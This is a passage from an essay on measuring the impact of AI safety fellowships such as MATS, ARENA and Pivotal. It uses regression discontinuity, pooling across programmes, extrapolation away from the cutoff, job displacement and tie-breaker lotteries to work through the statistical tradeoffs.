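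Together, these multipliers can greatly increase the sample a study needs. In McKenzie's example, an experiment needs 264 firms to detect a 20 per cent rise in profits, while a fuzzy design with a first stage of 60 percentage points and a multiplier of 9 needs 6,568.

A programme can calculate how small an effect its study could detect before tracing any applicants, because the answer depends mostly on how its scores are distributed. The calculation is worth doing, and free software exists for it, such as the package described in *Power, Sample Size, and Minimum Detectable Effect Calculations for RD Designs* (2026). After studying a school algebra course, Louie, Rhoads and Mark (2016) warn in *Challenges to using the regression discontinuity design in educational evaluations* that a regression discontinuity study with too few people, unlike a small experiment, may produce nothing useful.

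### What pooling adds and assumes

No single programme is likely to reach these numbers soon. Thomas-Walters puts cohort sizes at 12 to 16 people for LASR Labs and 30 for ARENA, which trains engineers for AI safety research. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* reports 129 alumni over seven cohorts, or about 18 per cohort.

Suppose an evaluator counts the lowest-ranked third of each cohort as narrow winners and finds an equal number of near misses. One round each of MATS, ARENA, LASR and Pivotal would supply roughly 42, 10, 5 and 6 narrow winners, or 63 in total. To detect a 10-point effect, she would need six or seven rounds of all four programs if she compared the two groups directly, and 17 to 25 if she fitted lines to the ranks.

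About two thirds of the pool would come from MATS, so the pooled estimate would mostly describe MATS. If MATS raised the share of applicants in the field by 15 points and the other programmes had no effect, the pooled estimate would be 10 points, which doesn't match the effect of any programme. A funder choosing between programmes needs separate estimates, and comparing these takes even more people. With 390 people in each group at each of two programmes, an evaluator could detect only a difference of about 14 points or more between the programmes' effects.

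Pooling also requires every programme to define its outcome in the same way and to trace rejected applicants equally well. The evaluator should give each programme and round its own baseline, as Fort and colleagues recommend, since applicants to a policy fellowship may have quite different prospects from applicants to an engineering course. Some people will appear more than once, perhaps because MATS narrowly rejected them and Pivotal narrowly accepted them. Counting them as separate people would make the margin of error look too small.

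Those repeated names are also useful because they show which near misses found a place elsewhere. Suppose everyone just above the cutoff attended a fellowship, 40 per cent of near misses attended another one, and the share who ended up in the field was 12 points higher above the cutoff. Crossing the cutoff then raised the chance of attending any fellowship by 60 points. Dividing 12 points by 0.6 gives 20 points, the effect of attending a fellowship rather than none. This works only if the fellowships are about equally effective, but no programme could make the calculation from its own files alone.

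### When a few fellows matter most

Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for AI safety courses raised a different objection to the proposed study. In a cohort of 15, the three best participants may often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The organisers run the programme mainly for those three, and admit the rest partly because they can't be sure in advance who the three will be. A near-miss comparison estimates the effect on the fifteenth person by comparing them with the similar sixteenth, so it doesn't measure the effect on the top three.

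Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Even if they achieve a great deal, little of it may be due to the fellowship, so the programme may make the most difference to applicants near the cutoff.

An invented cohort shows what each side has to assume. The value of a fellow's later research is in arbitrary units.

| | Value with the fellowship | Value without it, if the best need it | Value without it, if the best barely need it |
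|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the top 3 | 100 | 50 | 98 |
| Each of the other 12 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Effect on the whole cohort | | 198 | 54 |

A large enough near-miss comparison would find an effect of 4 units in both cases. Multiplying that by 15 gives 60, which is close to the true total if the best applicants barely need the fellowship, but less than a third of the true total if they do need it.

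The effect is largest at the cutoff only if the fellowship makes almost no difference to the best people, which is a stronger assumption than Thomas-Walters's reply first seems to need. Suppose that without the fellowship, each of the top three has a 95 per cent chance of doing equally well and a 5 per cent chance of producing nothing. The fellowship then adds 5 units on average to each person's output, more than the 4 it adds to the fifteenth person's. Starting a ten-year career six months earlier would also add about 5 units for someone who produces 10 a year.

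Thomas-Walters is more convincing about how the estimate can be used. The estimate at the cutoff comes closest to the effect on the next ten people, which a donor needs to know when deciding whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60. In the invented cohort, a sixteenth place would add about 4 units whichever story is true. Thomas-Walters concedes that the cutoff doesn't give the effect on everyone, which a donor needs to know when deciding whether the programme should exist. More money also doesn't always move the cutoff. Some programmes admit everyone who meets a fixed standard. Such a programme may have room for 25 people but take 15, and an extra grant would not lead it to admit the sixteenth.

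The objection also assumes that selectors can tell who will be exceptional. The person who raised it has not seen anyone admitted from the lowest-rated tenth finish in the top tenth. But the lowest-rated tenth of a cohort of 15 is only one or two people, so it would take many cohorts to show that this never happens. In the exercise that LawrenceC reported, the two people who later seemed most promising had not stood out at first. If some rare successes come from near the cutoff, a near-miss comparison would include them, but it would need a huge sample to detect an effect on their number. An evaluator would need about 2,300 people on each side of the cutoff to detect a fellowship doubling the chance of becoming an exceptional researcher from 1 to 2 per cent.

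### Estimating effects far from the cutoff

A few methods can estimate the effect on stronger applicants, but they require further assumptions. The obvious one extends the line fitted to the near misses far into the winners' scores. Angrist and Rokkanen (2012) tried this in *Wanna Get Away?* with applicants to Boston's selective public schools, known as exam schools. For applicants 15 percentiles above the cutoff for Boston Latin School, the most selective of these, the estimated effect on mathematics scores changed sign when they replaced one type of curve with another.

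They then tried a form of matching that uses the cutoff. In a sharp design, the score alone determines who wins. The conditional independence assumption is that an applicant's other recorded traits account for the whole relationship between her score and her later results. If it holds, an evaluator can ignore the score and match winners with losers on those traits.

This assumption, unlike the one behind ordinary matching, is partly testable. The evaluator checks whether, among winners with the same traits, those with better scores had better outcomes. Funding can't explain such a link, because all of them were funded. She then repeats the check among the losers. If the score still predicts the outcome in either group, the traits don't fully account for the link between them. If it predicts the outcome in neither group, she can match winners with losers who have the same traits, though perhaps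 only within the range of scores where the check succeeds.

In Boston, the check mostly succeeded for pupils who applied in ninth grade (at about 14), whose earlier test scores were only a year or two old. It failed for those who applied in seventh grade, whose latest scores were from fourth grade. Among the ninth-grade applicants, those well above the cutoff at Boston Latin School seemed to gain little from attending. At O'Bryant, the least selective exam school, admission would have raised the English scores of applicants below the cutoff by almost a fifth of a standard deviation, close to the estimate at the cutoff.

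The result for Boston Latin School fits Thomas-Walters's view that the strongest applicants would have done well anyway. But most of those pupils would otherwise have gone to another exam school, so the comparison is more like one between two fellowships than one between a fellowship and nothing. Research output can also vary more than test scores, since one researcher may produce ten times as much as her colleagues. The very strongest applicants had no match, because nobody with similar traits had missed the cutoff. A study of an AI safety programme would have the same problem with its top three applicants, and many applicants are newcomers whose records may predict little.

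Rokkanen (2015), in *Exam Schools, Ability, and the Effects of Affirmative Action*, instead treated test scores as imperfect measures of an unobserved ability. An evaluator could try the same if a programme has several separate assessments of each applicant, such as a coding test and reviewers' scores.

A programme that has changed its cutoff can compare applicants who faced different cutoffs. Suppose the Long-Term Future Fund's threshold was 2.5 for early applicants and 2.9 for later ones. Suppose also that among people who scored 2.4, whom the fund rejected in both periods, 30 per cent of early applicants and 36 per cent of later ones end up in the field. Among those who scored 2.7, the figures are 50 per cent for early applicants, who got grants, and 40 per cent for later ones, who didn't. The early group is 10 points ahead at 2.7 but 6 points behind at 2.4, where neither group got grants,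 so the estimated effect of a grant at 2.7 is 16 points. This estimate assumes that, without grants, the difference between the two groups would be the same at both scores, which *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) calls constant bias. A weaker version of the assumption requires this only among applicants with the same recorded traits.

When none of these assumptions is believable, an evaluator can report a range instead of a single figure. *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2024) develops such ranges for people well above the cutoff, partly to check whether the benefits are concentrated near it. All these methods become less precise farther from the cutoff, which would be a further problem for samples that are already too small.

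### Jobs filled and research done

Even if a fellowship helps more of the people it funds get AI safety jobs, they may only take jobs that other candidates would have filled. If one of those candidates was a narrowly rejected applicant, comparing the two groups counts the displacement twice, because the funded group has one more job and the rejected group has one fewer.

If 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses competed for 80 jobs, each group would get 40 without the fellowship. If the fellowship made winners more attractive to employers, they might get 50 jobs and the near misses 30. The comparison would then show an effect of 20 percentage points, though the winners gained only 10 and the field gained nobody. If the winners instead took those 10 extra jobs from candidates outside the study, the comparison would correctly estimate the winners' gain at 10 points, but the field would still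 gain nobody.

Thomas-Walters suggests finding out how common this is by asking hiring managers, at the point of hire, who else was in the final group and what the organisation would have done if the chosen candidate had not applied. It would also help to know how long vacancies stay open and how often employers re-advertise them. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that most programmes select and train researchers, even though skills in advocacy and running organisations are scarcer. If so, displacement is more likely for research posts than for roles that need those skills.

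A fellowship can still be valuable when a former fellow displaces another candidate. The employer may get a better researcher or avoid a long search, and a former fellow who founds an organisation creates jobs. A count of applicants in full-time work doesn't measure these benefits.

Job titles also don't measure the quality of the work. Two people with the same title count equally even if one produces most of a team's results. One alternative is the quality-adjusted researcher year, which gives more weight to a year of better research. In the discussion of *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, a commenter assumed that each new researcher costs the camp $30,000 and goes on to do ten such years, which gives 333 years per $1 million. That figure depends on the assumptions behind it, and would fall to 67 if only one in five of those researchers owed their career to the camp.

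Comparing fellows with narrowly rejected applicants could supply that missing fraction. A panel could rate the work of both groups without knowing who had been a fellow. The ratings would be noisy, since AI safety researchers tested by Baig and colleagues agreed about research proposals little more than expected by chance. This noise wouldn't favour either group, but the study would need more people.

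### Randomising part of an intake

One person who replied to the audit, drawing on experience in global health, suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for a single round. Comparing those accepted with those rejected could then show whether the fellowship helps and how. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected for three reasons. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS cannot make them accept anyone else. The most important results, such as new organisations, appear 6 to 18 months after the fellowship. And Kidd expects artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within a few years, so even slightly worse fellows now could waste scarce mentoring time.

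A compromise called a tie-breaker design would partly answer the first objection. The programme admits its top-ranked applicants, rejects the lowest-ranked and chooses among the rest by lottery. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) traces the idea to a 1969 paper by Donald Campbell, who co-authored the first regression discontinuity study. In Campbell's version, chance decided among people with identical scores. A study of college aid in Nebraska later used the version with three groups.

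Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculated how such a draw affects a study's efficiency and the total benefit from the places. They assumed that scores are evenly spread, that half the applicants get places and that the benefit of a place changes linearly with the score. If a share Δ of applicants enters the draw, the study is 1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²) times as efficient as one with a strict cutoff. Some benefit is lost because not every place goes to the people who would gain most, and this loss grows with Δ².

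| Share of applicants in the draw | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency compared with a strict cutoff | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Cost compared with a full draw | 0% | 6% | 25% | 56% | 100% |

Drawing lots for the middle half therefore gives 58 per cent of the efficiency of a full experiment, with a quarter of the loss from turning away higher-ranked applicants. There is a loss only if those applicants benefit more from a place, as Kidd's objection implies. If the strongest would succeed anyway, as Thomas-Walters suggests, they benefit less, and admitting strictly from the top is wasteful. A draw covers a range of ranks, so it could help show whether Kidd or Thomas-Walters is right.

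MATS could keep places for the mentors' 63 firmest choices and allocate the other 63 places by lottery among the remaining 126 people on the lists. Every mentor would get someone she had listed. On average, about 32 people who would have had an offer would lose it to someone from the waiting list. A mentor might still refuse to give up her second choice for her fourth. MATS could limit the lottery to mentors who volunteer and to candidates they consider equally good, but the sample would be smaller and the result would apply only to those mentors.

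One round with 63 winners and 63 losers could detect an effect of about 25 points, compared with 34 to 37 points for a rank-adjusted comparison of the whole list. Three rounds could detect an effect of about 14 points, but at two rounds a year, the third round's 18-month outcomes would arrive two and a half years after the first draw. This strengthens Kidd's objection about delay, because randomising only one round would probably fail to detect a moderate effect.

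The argument from short timelines also fits Owen and Varian's model. The best share to randomise is √(1 − b ÷ λ), where b measures how steeply the benefit rises with rank and λ is the value of a more precise estimate for later decisions. If the programme has few cohorts left in which to use the result, λ is small, and if λ is no larger than b, the programme should not randomise at all. Someone who shares Kidd's timelines and believes that mentors' rankings matter a great deal can therefore reasonably reject a random draw.

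These objections are much weaker against the retrospective study, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, because it doesn't change who gets a place or require mentors to accept fellows they didn't choose. The value of a draw also depends on who will use the result. MATS would apply it to its own later cohorts, but a funder of many fellowships could use it to decide how much to spend on all of them.
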